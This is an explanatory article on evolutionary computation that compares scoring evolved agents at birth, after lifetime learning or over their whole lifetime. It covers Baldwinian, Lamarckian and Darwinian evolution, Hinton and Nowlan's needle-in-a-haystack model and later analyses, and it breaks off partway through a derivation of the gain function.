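# Scoring evolved agents after they have learned: how the choice changes what evolution selects for

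## What does it mean to score an agent after it has learned?

Evolutionary computation is a way of designing neural networks, robots and other artificial agents by imitating natural selection. A program starts with a population of random designs, tests each one, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats the cycle over many generations. Engineers use this method to build working agents, and other researchers use it to study how evolution and learning interact in living things. In the simplest version, an agent follows the same fixed rules throughout its test. But many artificial agents also learn as they go, as animals do. Researchers then have to decide when to test them, because the agent that does best at first may not be the one that does best after practice.

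An agent's *genotype* is its inherited description, such as the starting weights of its neural network, its learning rule, or its body plan. The program builds the agent from the genotype, lets it act, and gives it a score, called its *fitness*. Selection gives genotypes with higher fitness more offspring in the next generation. Mutation introduces small copying errors, so offspring differ from their parents and there are new variants to select.

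*Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes a small, complete example. A hundred simulated agents each live in a grid world with ten scattered food tokens. An agent's neural network receives the direction and distance of the nearest food, along with the move the agent is about to make, and outputs the next move. The genotype is the network's initial connection weights, and fitness is the number of tokens the agent eats in its lifetime. The 20 best agents leave five copies each to form the next hundred, and the program slightly changes five randomly chosen weights in each copy.

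When learning is added, the same network also predicts what its sensors will register after its next move, and at every step the prediction error adjusts some of its weights. This error doesn't measure success at eating, but after a few generations the agents that learned to predict also got better at finding food during their lives. When an agent reproduces, the program discards the adjusted weights and copies the ones the agent was born with.

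*Lifetime learning* is any change in an agent's behaviour, caused by its own experience, between birth and the end of its evaluation. *Innate behaviour* is what the agent does at birth. Nolfi and Floreano use "learning" only for changes in connection weights, but they also mention networks with fixed weights that behave as if they were learning, because their internal activity carries a trace of past experience. The definition here deliberately includes both cases, since the difference between them doesn't affect the question of when to score.

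### Three places to take the score

The loop below marks each place where an experimenter could take the score. It assumes that a test measures the agent without changing it.

```
for each generation:
    for each genotype g:
        agent = build(g)
        s[0] = test(agent)            # innate behaviour
        for t = 1 to T:
            agent = learn(agent)
            s[t] = test(agent)

        score_at_birth       = s[0]
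        score_after_learning = s[T]
        score_over_lifetime  = average(s[0], ..., s[T])

        fitness(g) = one of these three
    population = mutated copies of the fittest genotypes
```

The *score at birth* measures only innate behaviour. The *score after learning* is measured once, after the learning period ends, so poor performance during learning doesn't affect it. The *score over the lifetime* sums or averages performance across the agent's whole life, so mistakes made while learning lower it.

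Take two agents, P and Q, and test each of them three times, once at birth and twice more as they learn.

| Agent | Test 1 (birth) | Test 2 | Test 3 (after learning) | Average of 3 tests | Average of 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 64 | 68 | 64 | 66.8 |
| Q | 20 | 30 | 90 | 46.7 | 77 |

P is competent from the start and improves a little, while Q does very badly on the first two tests and then excels. P wins on the score at birth, and Q wins on the score after learning. The average over three tests favours P because two of Q's three results are bad. The last column assumes that both agents live for ten tests and stay at the level they reached on the third. Q then has eight good results and two bad ones, and it wins. Q's average overtakes P's at the sixth test, so an experimenter who scores over the lifetime also chooses the winner, perhaps without noticing, by choosing how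 long agents live. The score after learning also depends on when learning stops. If it stops after the second test, P wins 64 to 30.

The genotype is θ, performance is U, and what the agent has learned by time t is Δ<sub>t</sub>θ. The score at birth is U(θ), the score after learning is U(θ + Δ<sub>T</sub>θ), and the score over the lifetime is the average of U(θ + Δ<sub>t</sub>θ) over all t. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses U(θ + Δ<sub>T</sub>θ) for any system in which individuals learn but transmit only what they inherited.

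Published experiments use both of the later scores, sometimes in one paper. In *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018), Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues evolved the starting weights of neural networks that then learned by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. In one task, each network had to fit a random wave-shaped curve. It took five learning steps on ten points of the curve, and its fitness came from its final error on ten other points, averaged over 25 curves. This was a score after learning, because errors before the fifth step did not affect fitness. In the other tasks, a simulated cheetah had to run at a given speed or in a given direction, and fitness was the sum of all rewards over ten episodes, including those from the clumsy early part of each. Fernando and colleagues note that the sum creates an implicit pressure to learn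 quickly. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), a study of simulated creatures whose bodies evolve, fitness is the reward at the end of lifetime learning.

### What the offspring inherit

The choice of when to score an agent doesn't determine what it passes to its offspring. In this literature, *Darwinian evolution* means evolution of agents that do not learn during their lives, so their scores at birth and after learning are the same. In *Baldwinian evolution*, selection acts on the score after learning, but offspring receive only the unlearned genotype. *Lamarckian evolution* uses the same score, but offspring also inherit the learned changes. It is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who argued in 1809 that animals pass on what they acquire through use. Usage is looser than these definitions. Fernando and colleagues also call their cheetah experiments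 Baldwinian, although fitness there is summed over the agent's whole life, and in many papers "Baldwinian" describes what is inherited more than when the agent is scored.

Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023), in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, built all three kinds of agent into one simulation. The environment is a string of ten bits, and an agent performs well to the extent that its own string matches. Agents gather resources at a rate set by the current match, and they divide once they have gathered enough. A Darwinian agent keeps the string it was born with. The other two kinds learn by flipping a random bit and flipping it back if their income drops, and each attempt costs some resources. At division a Baldwinian agent copies its original string, with occasional errors, while a Lamarckian agent copies its current string without error, which leaves learning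 as the only source of new variation. Suppose that a parent is born with six matching bits and that, if it can learn, it reaches nine. Leaving copying errors aside:

| Type of evolution | What earns offspring | What offspring inherit | Parent's final match | Offspring's match at birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | innate behaviour | genotype | 6 | 6 |
| Baldwinian | learned behaviour | unlearned genotype | 9 | 6 |
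| Lamarckian | learned behaviour | learned string | 9 | 9 |

Thomsen and Rasmussen point out that Baldwinian agents become Darwinian ones if they never try anything. The simulation also tracked how well the *inherited* strings matched at birth, but this score didn't affect which agents reproduced. In the Baldwinian population, learned performance rose quickly, but the inherited strings improved more slowly than in the Darwinian population because Baldwinian agents spent resources on learning and so divided less often.

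Lamarckian inheritance is easy in that model because the genotype and the learned state are strings of the same kind. It is just as easy when the genotype is a set of starting weights, but it can be impossible in other cases. Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* describes a genotype that sets the biases of a program, which then learns a decision tree from data. Lamarckian inheritance, unlike Baldwinian evolution, would need an algorithm that converts the finished tree back into biases for the offspring to inherit, and nobody has one.

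### Baldwin's proposal, and what became of the name

In 1896, while biologists were debating whether acquired characters could become hereditary, the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin published *A New Factor in Evolution*. He argued that an animal that can adjust its behaviour during its life survives where a rigid one dies, and that its survival preserves whatever inborn variations made the adjustment possible. Later generations vary around that new starting point, and inborn variations in the same direction can accumulate until the behaviour needs little or no learning (later authors call this replacement genetic assimilation). Baldwin imagined creatures that first discovered, under pressure, how to grip with the thumb opposite the fingers. If the young that failed to do so died, the survivors would be those able to learn the grip, and the species would have as long as it needed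 for an instinct to appear. Natural selection would then act on organisms according to "what they can do, rather than to what they are", which is very nearly the difference between scoring after learning and scoring at birth.

None of this requires Lamarckian inheritance. Turney gives the example of an animal that stretches its neck to reach high leaves. Lamarck expected its young to be born with slightly longer necks. In Baldwin's account, the young inherit the ability to stretch. If longer necks appear generations later, they come from ordinary variation and selection, and stretching gives the population time for this to happen. Griffiths, in *Beyond the Baldwin Effect*, stresses that no individual in the story inherits an acquired character from a parent, although a biologist looking only at the population might think that acquired characters had become hereditary. Turney can therefore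 call the Baldwin effect "purely Darwinian" in the ordinary biological sense of the word, not the narrow one above.

The terminology has been inconsistent from the beginning. Baldwin called the process "organic selection", but Griffiths shows that a year earlier he had used the phrase for the way a single animal keeps its successful movements and drops the rest. Henry Fairfield Osborn and Conwy Lloyd Morgan also proposed much the same process independently in 1896. According to Radick, in *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900*, the name "Baldwin effect" dates from 1953, when the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson defined it in three steps: individuals acquire a useful modification, hereditary variations with a similar effect occur, and selection spreads them. By that definition, the Baldwin effect occurs only once something learned has become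 inborn.

Other authors define the Baldwin effect with fewer requirements, or different ones. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) examines what it calls a recent incarnation, the "Baldwin expediting effect", which concerns only whether plasticity speeds up evolution. (Plasticity is a broader biological term that includes tanning and calluses as well as learning.) *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) counts two transitions, one in which plasticity becomes valuable and one in which genes take over the trait. Turney thinks there is no single effect, only a cluster of costs and benefits, and that learning can slow evolution as well as speed it up.

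These differences matter when someone reports finding the effect. In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) simulated a grid of competing cells, each with its own neural network. In one condition, evolution changed one part of the network and reinforcement learning (learning from reward) changed the rest. They decline to call the result a Baldwin effect, because combining evolution with learning does not demonstrate one. Showing it would take separate experiments that remove one ingredient at a time. Their caution seems right, and it applies to a lot of older work. In its broadest sense, the term covers any influence of lifetime learning on genetic evolution without inheritance of what was learned. This definition has the advantage of leaving open whether the influence helps.

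### What changes with the choice

Even P and Q show how large that influence can be. Suppose they are the entire population, each leaves offspring in proportion to its score, and there is no mutation. Their average innate score is 40. If fitness is the score at birth, P leaves three offspring for each one of Q's, and the next generation's average innate score is 50. If fitness is the score after learning, Q leaves about 1.3 for each one of P's, and the average innate score falls to about 37. If fitness is the three-test average, P leaves somewhat more offspring than Q, and the average innate score rises to about 43. Selection raises the average of the score used as fitness in each case, but agents can become worse at birth as that average rises.

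Frank's starting point, the Price equation, does this bookkeeping in general. It splits the change in a population's average trait into two terms:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here w is fitness relative to the population average. The covariance term measures whether agents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term measures how far offspring differ from their parents, giving more weight to parents with higher fitness. In Baldwinian evolution learning enters only through w, whereas in Lamarckian evolution it also enters the last term, because offspring inherit what their parents learned. With P and Q scored after learning, Lamarckian offspring would start at about 80.5 on average, a level that Baldwinian offspring reach only by learning again.

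Scoring agents after learning changes the strength of selection as well as its direction. If Q had finished at 70 instead of 90, the scores after learning would be 68 and 70, and the two agents would leave almost equal numbers of offspring even though their genotypes differed just as much. Researchers call this weakening the hiding effect. A rule like Nolfi and Floreano's, under which the best fifth all reproduce equally, depends only on rank, so a narrow gap can still determine which agent reproduces, though a little noise in the test can reverse the order.

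Frank argues that when agents transmit only their starting parameters (Baldwinian inheritance), those parameters evolve over many generations to encode a better learning process, whereas Lamarckian inheritance evolves a better direct response to the particular challenge. The curve-fitting task of Fernando and colleagues fits the Baldwinian account well. Each agent meets new curves, and a network that could not learn could do no better than produce the average curve, so evolution has to find a good starting point for learning. But Thomsen and Rasmussen's target string can stay the same for the whole run, and a Baldwinian genotype can then come to encode the answer itself. Either outcome can produce a high score after learning. To distinguish them, an experimenter must also test the agent at birth and subtract that score from the later one. The difference, its *learning delta*, is 8 for P and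 70 for Q.

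## Why can scoring after learning find solutions that scoring at birth misses?

P and Q were both already in the population, so selection only had to choose between them. Usually evolution must first find a good genotype, which it does in small steps that each raise the score a little. This fails when a nearly right genotype scores no higher than one that is far from right. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, built a deliberately extreme problem of this kind and showed that a population of learning agents can solve it.

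Each agent in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useful only if all 20 are set correctly. An agent with 19 correct settings does no better than an agent with none. Hinton and Nowlan compare the correct network to a needle in a haystack, because no other network gives any clue to where it is.

### Twenty switches and a thousand guesses

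The genotype has 20 genes, one for each connection, and each gene comes in three versions, called alleles. Allele 1 fixes the connection at the right setting for life, allele 0 fixes it at the wrong one, and allele "?" gives it a switch that the agent can flip. The agent learns by crude trial and error. It sets all its switches at random, checks whether the network works, and tries again if it doesn't, up to 1,000 times. When a guess works, the agent stops and keeps those settings.

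Fitness depends on the number of guesses, i, that the agent used:

F = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i) / 1,000

An agent born with twenty 1s needs no guesses and scores 20. One that succeeds on guess 500 scores 10.5. An agent that never succeeds scores 1, and this includes any agent with a single 0, however good its other 19 genes are. This is a score over the lifetime, since slow learners lose points, whereas a score taken only after learning would give 20 to every agent that had succeeded by the end. The difference matters little here, because both scores give credit for something the agent couldn't do at birth.

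The population has 1,000 agents. Hinton and Nowlan drew the first generation at random, making each gene a 0 with probability 0.25, a 1 with probability 0.25 and a "?" with probability 0.5. Fitter agents are more likely to become parents, and each child gets the first part of its genotype from one parent and the rest from the other. There is no mutation, and a "?" stays a "?" in the child even if the parent found the right setting.

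Without the question marks, each gene would be a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and all 20 would be right with probability (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, or 1 in 1,048,576. Turney points out in *How to Shift Bias* that 1,000 agents over 50 generations make only 50,000 trials. A random search of that size has about a 5% chance of finding the right genotype.

With question marks, an agent is still in the running as long as it has no 0s. The probability of that is (3/4)<sup>20</sup>, or 0.0032, so about three of the 1,000 starting agents have a chance. It usually isn't a good chance. Among genes that are not 0s, question marks outnumber 1s by two to one, so a typical agent of this sort has about 13 switches to guess, and each guess works with probability 1 in 8,192. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, added up the chances for every possible number of switches and found that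 a random starting agent succeeds with probability 0.000558. The first generation therefore has a 43% chance of containing at least one success, against about 0.1% if nobody could learn. (Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, gives the higher figure of 0.00198, but his formula assumes ten switches per agent. That is the average for the whole population and too low for the agents without 0s.)

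Early luck helps, but how the scores change as a genotype gets closer to the answer matters more. The table compares two ways of scoring agents that have no 0s. One counts only the first guess, the closest this model comes to scoring at birth, and gives 20 for a success and 1 for a failure. The other uses Hinton and Nowlan's formula with all 1,000 guesses, and its expected values were worked out by Harvey.

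| "?" genes (the rest are 1s) | Chance that one guess works | Expected fitness, first guess only | Average guesses used | Expected fitness, up to 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1.01 |
| 13 | 1 in 8,192 | 1.00 | 941 | 2.11 |
| 11 | 1 in 2,048 | 1.01 | 791 | 4.96 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 1.04 | 440 | 11.65 |
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 1.15 | 128 | 17.57 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1.59 | 32 | 19.39 |
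| 3 | 1 in 8 | 3.38 | 8 | 19.85 |
| 0 | born right | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The last column is calculated from the average number of guesses. If an agent has q question marks, each guess succeeds with probability p = 1/2<sup>q</sup>, and the average number of guesses used, with a limit of 1,000, is (1 − (1 − p)<sup>1000</sup>)/p. For nine question marks this is 440, so the value in the last column is 20 − 19 × 440/1,000, or about 11.6.

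When agents are scored after learning, replacing two of an agent's 13 question marks with 1s more than doubles its expected fitness. The next two replacements more than double it again. When only the first guess counts, the same four replacements together raise the score by less than 4%, so selection would hardly favor them. Hinton and Nowlan compare scoring after learning to searching for a needle in a haystack "when someone tells you when you are ...".

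In a fitness landscape, each point is a genotype and its height is its fitness. Without learning, this landscape is flat except for a single spike. Learning adds a slope around the spike. Turney's general rule is that an agent that explores during its life has roughly the fitness of the best behaviour it can reach, so the ground near a peak rises almost to the peak's height. This works only if similar genotypes produce similar behaviour. Otherwise, the behaviours an agent finds by exploring don't indicate which nearby genotypes are good.

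The model also relies on the substantial assumption that an agent knows when it has succeeded, as Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge in a footnote. An agent that kept guessing after finding the right network would lose it again. But Belew points out that independent random guessing is a lower bound on what learning can do. Any method that uses the results of earlier guesses would reach the answer from further away, provided those results contain some information.

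### What happened over 50 generations

The 0s disappeared within about 20 generations. According to *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), the remaining genes then settled at about 55% 1s and 45% question marks and barely changed for the rest of the run. So an average agent at generation 50 had eleven 1s and nine question marks, with an expected fitness of about 11.6. Turney puts the expected fitness without learning at about 1. But even at generation 50, an average agent's first guess at birth works only once in 512 times.

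Hinton and Nowlan attribute the leftover question marks to weak selection, since a few guesses will set the switches when only a few are left. The table supports this for the last three or so, which together make less than a 1% difference to fitness. But weak selection doesn't explain why replacement should stop at nine. According to Harvey's figures, going from nine question marks to eight gives a strong advantage, raising expected fitness from 11.6 to 15.2.

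When Harvey ran the model again, replacement did continue. After 500 generations, his 20 runs ended with between 6% and 20% question marks, or roughly one to four per agent, which gives an expected fitness above 19.6. He couldn't account for the original 45%, but suggested that it might come from a quirk in the program or from a graph drawn by hand as a rough guide. So 11.6, the fitness of the agents in the published graph, probably understates how well the learning population does.

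The few question marks that survived in Harvey's runs had a different cause. The first successful agent has up to 20 times the fitness of the other agents, and within about ten generations half or more of the population's genes descend from it. Its question marks spread along with its 1s, which geneticists call hitch-hiking. After that, the agents are nearly equal in fitness, and which allele takes over at each position depends on chance. In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs, at least one gene ended up as "?" in every agent. Without mutation, a 1 can't return to that position, so agents in every later generation have to learn that setting.

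### Could evolution have done it without learning?

Hinton and Nowlan report that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They say that the right genotype is very unlikely to appear, and that mating would break it up if it did. A perfect agent, they say, would have fewer than one perfect child on average, so the genotype would die out. The biologist John Maynard Smith agreed in a commentary published the same year. Most people who cited the model took this for granted for almost three decades.

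In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari checked the claim about mating and found it wrong for a population in which half the genes are 1s. Suppose a perfect agent is the first parent and the program cuts the genotype at a random place. The child gets the perfect agent's genes up to the cut and the mate's genes after it, so it is perfect only if the mate's genes after the cut are all 1s. The chance of this is 1/2 if one gene is left after the cut, 1/4 if two are left, and so on. The average over the 19 possible cuts is almost exactly 1/19. The perfect agent has 20 times the fitness of its rivals, so it is the first parent in about 20 matings, which yields slightly more than one perfect child. It is the second parent about as often, which brings the total to about two. Once a perfect agent appears, its descendants can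 therefore multiply quickly.

The simulations were consistent with this. With 1,000 agents, no learning, and equal numbers of 0s and 1s at the start, the right genotype took over the whole population in 14 of 100 runs, all within 150 generations. In a larger set of runs with no time limit, it took over with probability 0.172, after 174 generations on average.

These runs did not use Hinton and Nowlan's starting proportions, though. In the 1987 model only a quarter of the genes start as 1s, and a "?" is as useless as a 0 to an agent that can't learn. Repeating the mating calculation with a quarter of 1s gives a perfect agent only about 0.7 perfect children, so the original claim holds at those proportions. Two of the three critics returned to the original proportions in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017) and followed up to 100 million runs, each until the right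 genotype had taken over or could no longer do so. With learning, the fully innate solution took over with probability 0.167. They estimated the probability without learning at about 9 in 100 million by extending a curve fitted to populations that started with more 1s. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too low, the solution is still more than 10,000 times as likely to take over with learning.

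| Starting genes | Guesses per agent | Probability that the innate solution takes over | Average generations when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| half 1s, half 0s | none | 0.172 | 174 |
| quarter 1s, quarter 0s, half "?" | up to 1,000 | 0.167 | 2,026 |
| quarter 1s, quarter 0s, half "?" | none | about 0.00000009 | not given |

The fair comparison depends on the question. If a population already carries the "?" alleles, comparing the last two rows shows that the ability to learn adds about six orders of magnitude. But an engineer deciding whether to build learning into the agents would compare the first two rows, because without learning there would be no reason to include a "?" allele, and the natural starting point would be half 1s and half 0s. In that comparison, learning doesn't make the solution become innate more often, and it takes more than ten times as long.

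If the aim is instead a population that can do the task after practice, learning does better in this comparison too, and gets there quickly. In about five out of six runs without learning, the population never gets the right network, because the last 1 at some position disappears by chance. In all 20 of Harvey's runs with learning, the learners could produce the right network, even though hardly any of those populations could still make it fully innate.

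Scoring after learning can also take more computation. Santos and colleagues calculate that 100,000 non-learning agents per generation, starting with half 1s, do about as well as 1,000 learners making up to a million guesses between them, so one extra agent is worth about ten guesses. Hinton and Nowlan had claimed that a guess is almost as helpful as a new organism and takes far fewer resources. The claim about resources is surely right for animals, since trying something takes far less time and energy than growing another animal. In a computer, though, a guess can take as much computation as testing a new agent, in which case the learners would need more computation on this problem.

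The result also depends on how many of the possible settings an agent can try while learning. Belew noticed that each agent's 1,000 guesses nearly match the 1,024 possible settings of ten switches, half of the 20 genes. Santos and colleagues report that if the genotype grows to 30 genes while the limit stays at 1,000 guesses, the search takes more than 1,000 generations, even in an arbitrarily large population. Fontanari and Santos show that learning can also be too easy. With 20 genes, a limit of about 250 guesses is best for making the learned solution innate, because agents that can always find the answer easily gain little from being born with it. Fontanari and Santos also find that learning lowers the chance of an innate solution when question marks are rare at the start.

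Fontanari and Santos argue that the 1987 runs, which stopped after 50 generations, showed only that selection favours learning. On their definition, the Baldwin effect requires the question marks to disappear. This is a fair objection to calling the result the Baldwin effect, but it doesn't change the main finding that selection on what agents achieve after practice led the population to genotypes from which the needle is easy to find.

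Cooperation can also give an almost complete genotype some credit. Houghton used it in place of learning. His agents have 20 genes that are each 0 or 1, with 30% 1s at the start, and are put in random groups of four. A group succeeds if, for each gene, at least one member has a 1. At the start, practically no individual has all 20 1s it would need to succeed alone, but about one group in 250 succeeds. The average number of 1s per agent rises quickly from 6 to about 16. It then rises more slowly because groups of such agents already succeed 97% of the time, which weakens selection, as happens with the last few question marks when learning makes success nearly certain.

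### A trap that becomes a plateau

Hinton and Nowlan thought that learning would help evolution only on landscapes that are hard to search without it, and they called their single spike an extreme case. On a spike, partial progress doesn't raise the score, but on some other problems it lowers the score, so selection pushes the population away from the solution. Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, proved how long three kinds of evolution take on one such problem.

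In the problem, DeceptiveLeadingBlocks, the goal is a string of n bits that are all 1s. The scoring function divides the string into blocks of k bits and evaluates them from left to right. Each block of all 1s before the first block containing a 0 adds k points. That first block with a 0 adds k − 1 points minus the number of 1s in it, and later blocks add nothing. Adding a 1 to that block therefore lowers the score by one point unless it completes the block.

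The program keeps one parent, a string of n bits. In each generation it copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent if the copy scores at least as well. The Darwinian version does nothing more. The other two versions add a local search, which represents lifetime learning. The search tries flipping each bit, makes the single flip that raises the score most, and repeats until no flip helps. Both of these versions score the improved string, but only the Lamarckian one passes it on.

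Take blocks of four bits and look at the first block, leaving aside any points from later ones:

| Block in the genotype | Score at birth | Block after local search | Score after local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 3 | 0000 | 3 |
| 1000 | 2 | 0000 | 3 |
| 1100 | 1 | 0000 | 3 |
| 1110 | 0 | 1111 | 4 |
| 1111 | 4 | 1111 | 4 |

When agents are scored at birth, 0000 is a trap. Any copy with one, two or three 1s scores worse and is discarded, so escaping requires flipping all four bits at once. When agents are scored after local search, 0000, 1000 and 1100 all score 3, because local search turns the last two back into 0000. A Baldwinian copy with a single 1 therefore scores as well as its parent and replaces it, and its own copies can gain a second 1 in the same way. Once a copy gains a third 1, local search finds the fourth and the score rises to 4.

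Lamarckian evolution uses the same score as Baldwinian evolution but benefits much less from it. If a copy has one or two 1s, local search erases them and the program stores 0000 as the new genotype. A single copy therefore has to flip at least three of the four bits to escape. In a string of 100 bits, escaping this first trap takes on average about 100 million copies with Darwinian evolution, about 250,000 with Lamarckian, and about 160 with Baldwinian.

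The Baldwinian parent wanders across the plateau at random, because 1100 scores no higher than 0000. It gets across because the program accepts copies that score the same as the parent. If the program accepted only strict improvements, a Baldwinian parent at 0000 would also have to flip three bits at once. The wandering takes longer as blocks grow. The average number of single-bit changes from all 0s to the edge of the plateau is about 6 for four bits, 12 for five and 20 for six. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, a genotype closer to the solution scores higher because it needs fewer guesses. A plateau gives no such guidance, but it's still far better than a slope that leads away from the solution.

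A string has n/k blocks, and on average evolution falls into a trap at a fixed share of them, so the total time has one more factor of n than the time for one escape. For any fixed block length k of at least 2, Benito and colleagues proved that the number of copies grows with the length of the string as follows:

- Darwinian: n<sup>k+1</sup>
- Lamarckian: n<sup>k</sup>
- Baldwinian: n<sup>2</sup>

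These are growth rates, accurate up to a constant factor that can depend on k. They measure the time until the program first produces the all-1s string, by either mutation or local search. In the Baldwinian version, local search will normally produce it first. Five genotypes of a four-bit block count as solved: 1111 and the four with a single 0. Mutation moves among them without bias, so in the long run about four out of five solved blocks in the genotype still contain a 0. Learning completes these blocks, as it does the agents with leftover question marks.

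### Charging for the local search

So far each copy has counted as one unit of work, but a Baldwinian or Lamarckian copy also needs a local search. In the worst case, every step of that search tests all n possible flips. Benito and colleagues redo the comparison assuming this worst case and counting every test.

A Lamarckian parent has already been improved by local search, and a copy of it differs in only a few bits. Repairing those bits takes a few steps of n tests each, which raises the total from n<sup>k</sup> to n<sup>k+1</sup> and cancels the advantage over Darwinian evolution. The Baldwinian version needs more tests because its genotype never keeps the repairs. A fixed share of the solved blocks are one bit short in the genotype, so local search has to complete them again for every copy, and their number can be proportional to n. That takes about n steps of n tests for each of n<sup>2</sup>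 copies, or n<sup>4</sup> tests in total.

| Block length k | Darwinian and Lamarckian tests | Baldwinian tests | Fewer tests on long strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n<sup>3</sup> | n<sup>4</sup> | Darwinian and Lamarckian |
| 3 | n<sup>4</sup> | n<sup>4</sup> | same growth rate |
| 4 | n<sup>5</sup> | n<sup>4</sup> | Baldwinian |
| 5 | n<sup>6</sup> | n<sup>4</sup> | Baldwinian |

The paper states that the Baldwinian version is better for all k > 4, but its bounds already favor that version at k = 4, where they are n<sup>4</sup> for the Baldwinian version and n<sup>5</sup> for the Lamarckian one. The paper also considers the case where Lamarckian local search takes only about one test per copy, while all the Baldwinian version's tests still count. The Lamarckian bound is then n<sup>k</sup> and the Baldwinian bound is n<sup>4</sup>, so the two tie at k = 4 and the Baldwinian version leads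 from k = 5.

On this problem, scoring after learning is worth the extra computation once the traps are deep enough. With shallow traps, waiting for the right two bits to flip together works at least as well. The problem also suits Baldwinian evolution unusually well, because local search undoes partial progress every time and only the Baldwinian genotype preserves it. Where local search makes lasting progress, copying the result into the genotype can save a lot of work, as in some robot experiments.

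### Results on graphs

Benito and colleagues also ran experiments on two standard problems about graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by links. One is to find the largest independent set, which is a set of nodes with no links between them. The other, maximum cut, is to divide the nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The test graphs came from three random models, in small versions of 200 to 300 nodes and large ones of 700 to 1,200. The evolving populations now held 10 to 250 solutions, and the researchers tuned the settings separately for each method and type of graph. They ran every method three times on each of 7,500 test graphs per type.

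The table gives average scores for the large graphs, and higher scores are better. The last column gives the scores of a program built for independent sets and a general optimiser that had up to an hour for each maximum-cut graph.

| Problem and random graph model | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Baldwinian | Specialised program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set, Erdős–Rényi | 30.7 | 37.8 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
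| Independent set, Barabási–Albert | 405.7 | 429.0 | 433.6 | 433.8 |
| Independent set, RB | 31.2 | 37.1 | 36.9 | 42.6 |
| Maximum cut, Erdős–Rényi | 23,549 | 23,862 | 23,857 | 23,884 |
| Maximum cut, Barabási–Albert | 1,186 | 1,248 | 1,248 | 1,260 |
| Maximum cut, RB | 31,623 | 32,001 | 32,001 | 33,914 |

Darwinian evolution came last in every row, by as much as 27% on the Erdős–Rényi graphs. But the methods did not get equal amounts of computing, because each run had a budget of 40,000 fitness evaluations and a new solution counted as one evaluation however long its local search took. In a small timing test on the large RB graphs, an independent-set run took about 2.5 seconds for the Darwinian version, 3.4 for the Lamarckian and 19.7 for the Baldwinian. In the time the Baldwinian run took, the Darwinian version could have tested nearly eight times as many solutions. That might not have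 closed the gap, because its progress levelled off at a lower score within the budget, but the experiment didn't test this. The Lamarckian version matched the Baldwinian one on those graphs in about a sixth of the time.

For independent sets, the "local search" is only a repair step. It repeatedly removes the node with the most links to other chosen nodes until no links are left. It never adds a node, so the result may still be easy to improve. Repair still greatly changes the fitness landscape. The Darwinian score for a set that breaks the rule is minus the number of forbidden links, so a set of 50 nodes with one forbidden link scores −1, worse than an empty set. Repair removes one of the two linked nodes and raises the score to 49. Part of the Darwinian version's poor results therefore comes from a harsh penalty for small violations, and a gentler penalty might have narrowed the gap without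 any learning.

Maximum cut has no constraints to violate, and its method is a true local search that moves nodes between the groups until no single move improves the solution. This search improved on Darwinian evolution for every type of graph, but by less than 6%. Whether offspring inherited the improved solution made almost no difference. Benito and colleagues also tried a hybrid that writes the improved solution back into the genotype with an adjustable probability. The best probability they found was 0.15 for every independent-set dataset and 0.9 for five of the six maximum-cut datasets.

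## When does scoring after learning strengthen selection, and when does it weaken it?

On Hinton and Nowlan's spike and in the deceptive blocks, scores at birth gave evolution no useful guidance. On many easier problems, a slightly better genotype already does slightly better at birth, and learning changes how many extra offspring this advantage brings. Paenke's *Dynamics of Evolution and Learning* (2008) tabulated 22 works on the subject, starting with Baldwin's 1896 paper. Some found that learning speeds evolution up, some found that it slows evolution down, and a few found both. Two years earlier, *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, by Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, had proposed a rule for telling many of these cases apart.

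The rule depends on ratios. Suppose a weak agent has a fitness of 0.5 at birth and a strong one has 0.75, and each leaves offspring in proportion to its fitness. The strong agent then leaves 1.5 times as many offspring as the weak one. Paenke gives two examples of how learning might change this:

| | Weak agent's fitness | Strong agent's fitness | Strong ÷ weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
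| Learning, case 1 | 0.56 | 1.07 | 1.9 |
| Learning, case 2 | 1.44 | 1.75 | 1.2 |

In case 1, learning multiplies the weak agent's fitness by 1.12 and the strong agent's by 1.43, so selection for the stronger genotype increases. In case 2, both agents benefit much more, but learning multiplies the weak agent's fitness by 2.88 and the strong agent's by only 2.33. The strong agent's lead in offspring therefore shrinks, although it gains slightly more points (1.00 against 0.94).

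### The gain function

Suppose the genotype is a single number x, with fitness f(x) at birth and f<sub>l</sub>(x) after learning. Biologists measure the strength of selection by the proportional change in fitness that a small change in the genotype produces. This is f′(x)/f(x) without learning and f<sub>l</sub>′(x)/f<sub>l</sub>(x) with learning, where the prime denotes the slope of the function.

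To compare the two, Paenke and colleagues define the gain function:

g(x) = f<sub>l</sub>(x) / f(x)

This is the factor by which learning multiplies the fitness of an agent with genotype x. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, log g = log f<sub>l</sub> − log f. The slope of the logarithm of any positive function is the function's slope divided by its value, so

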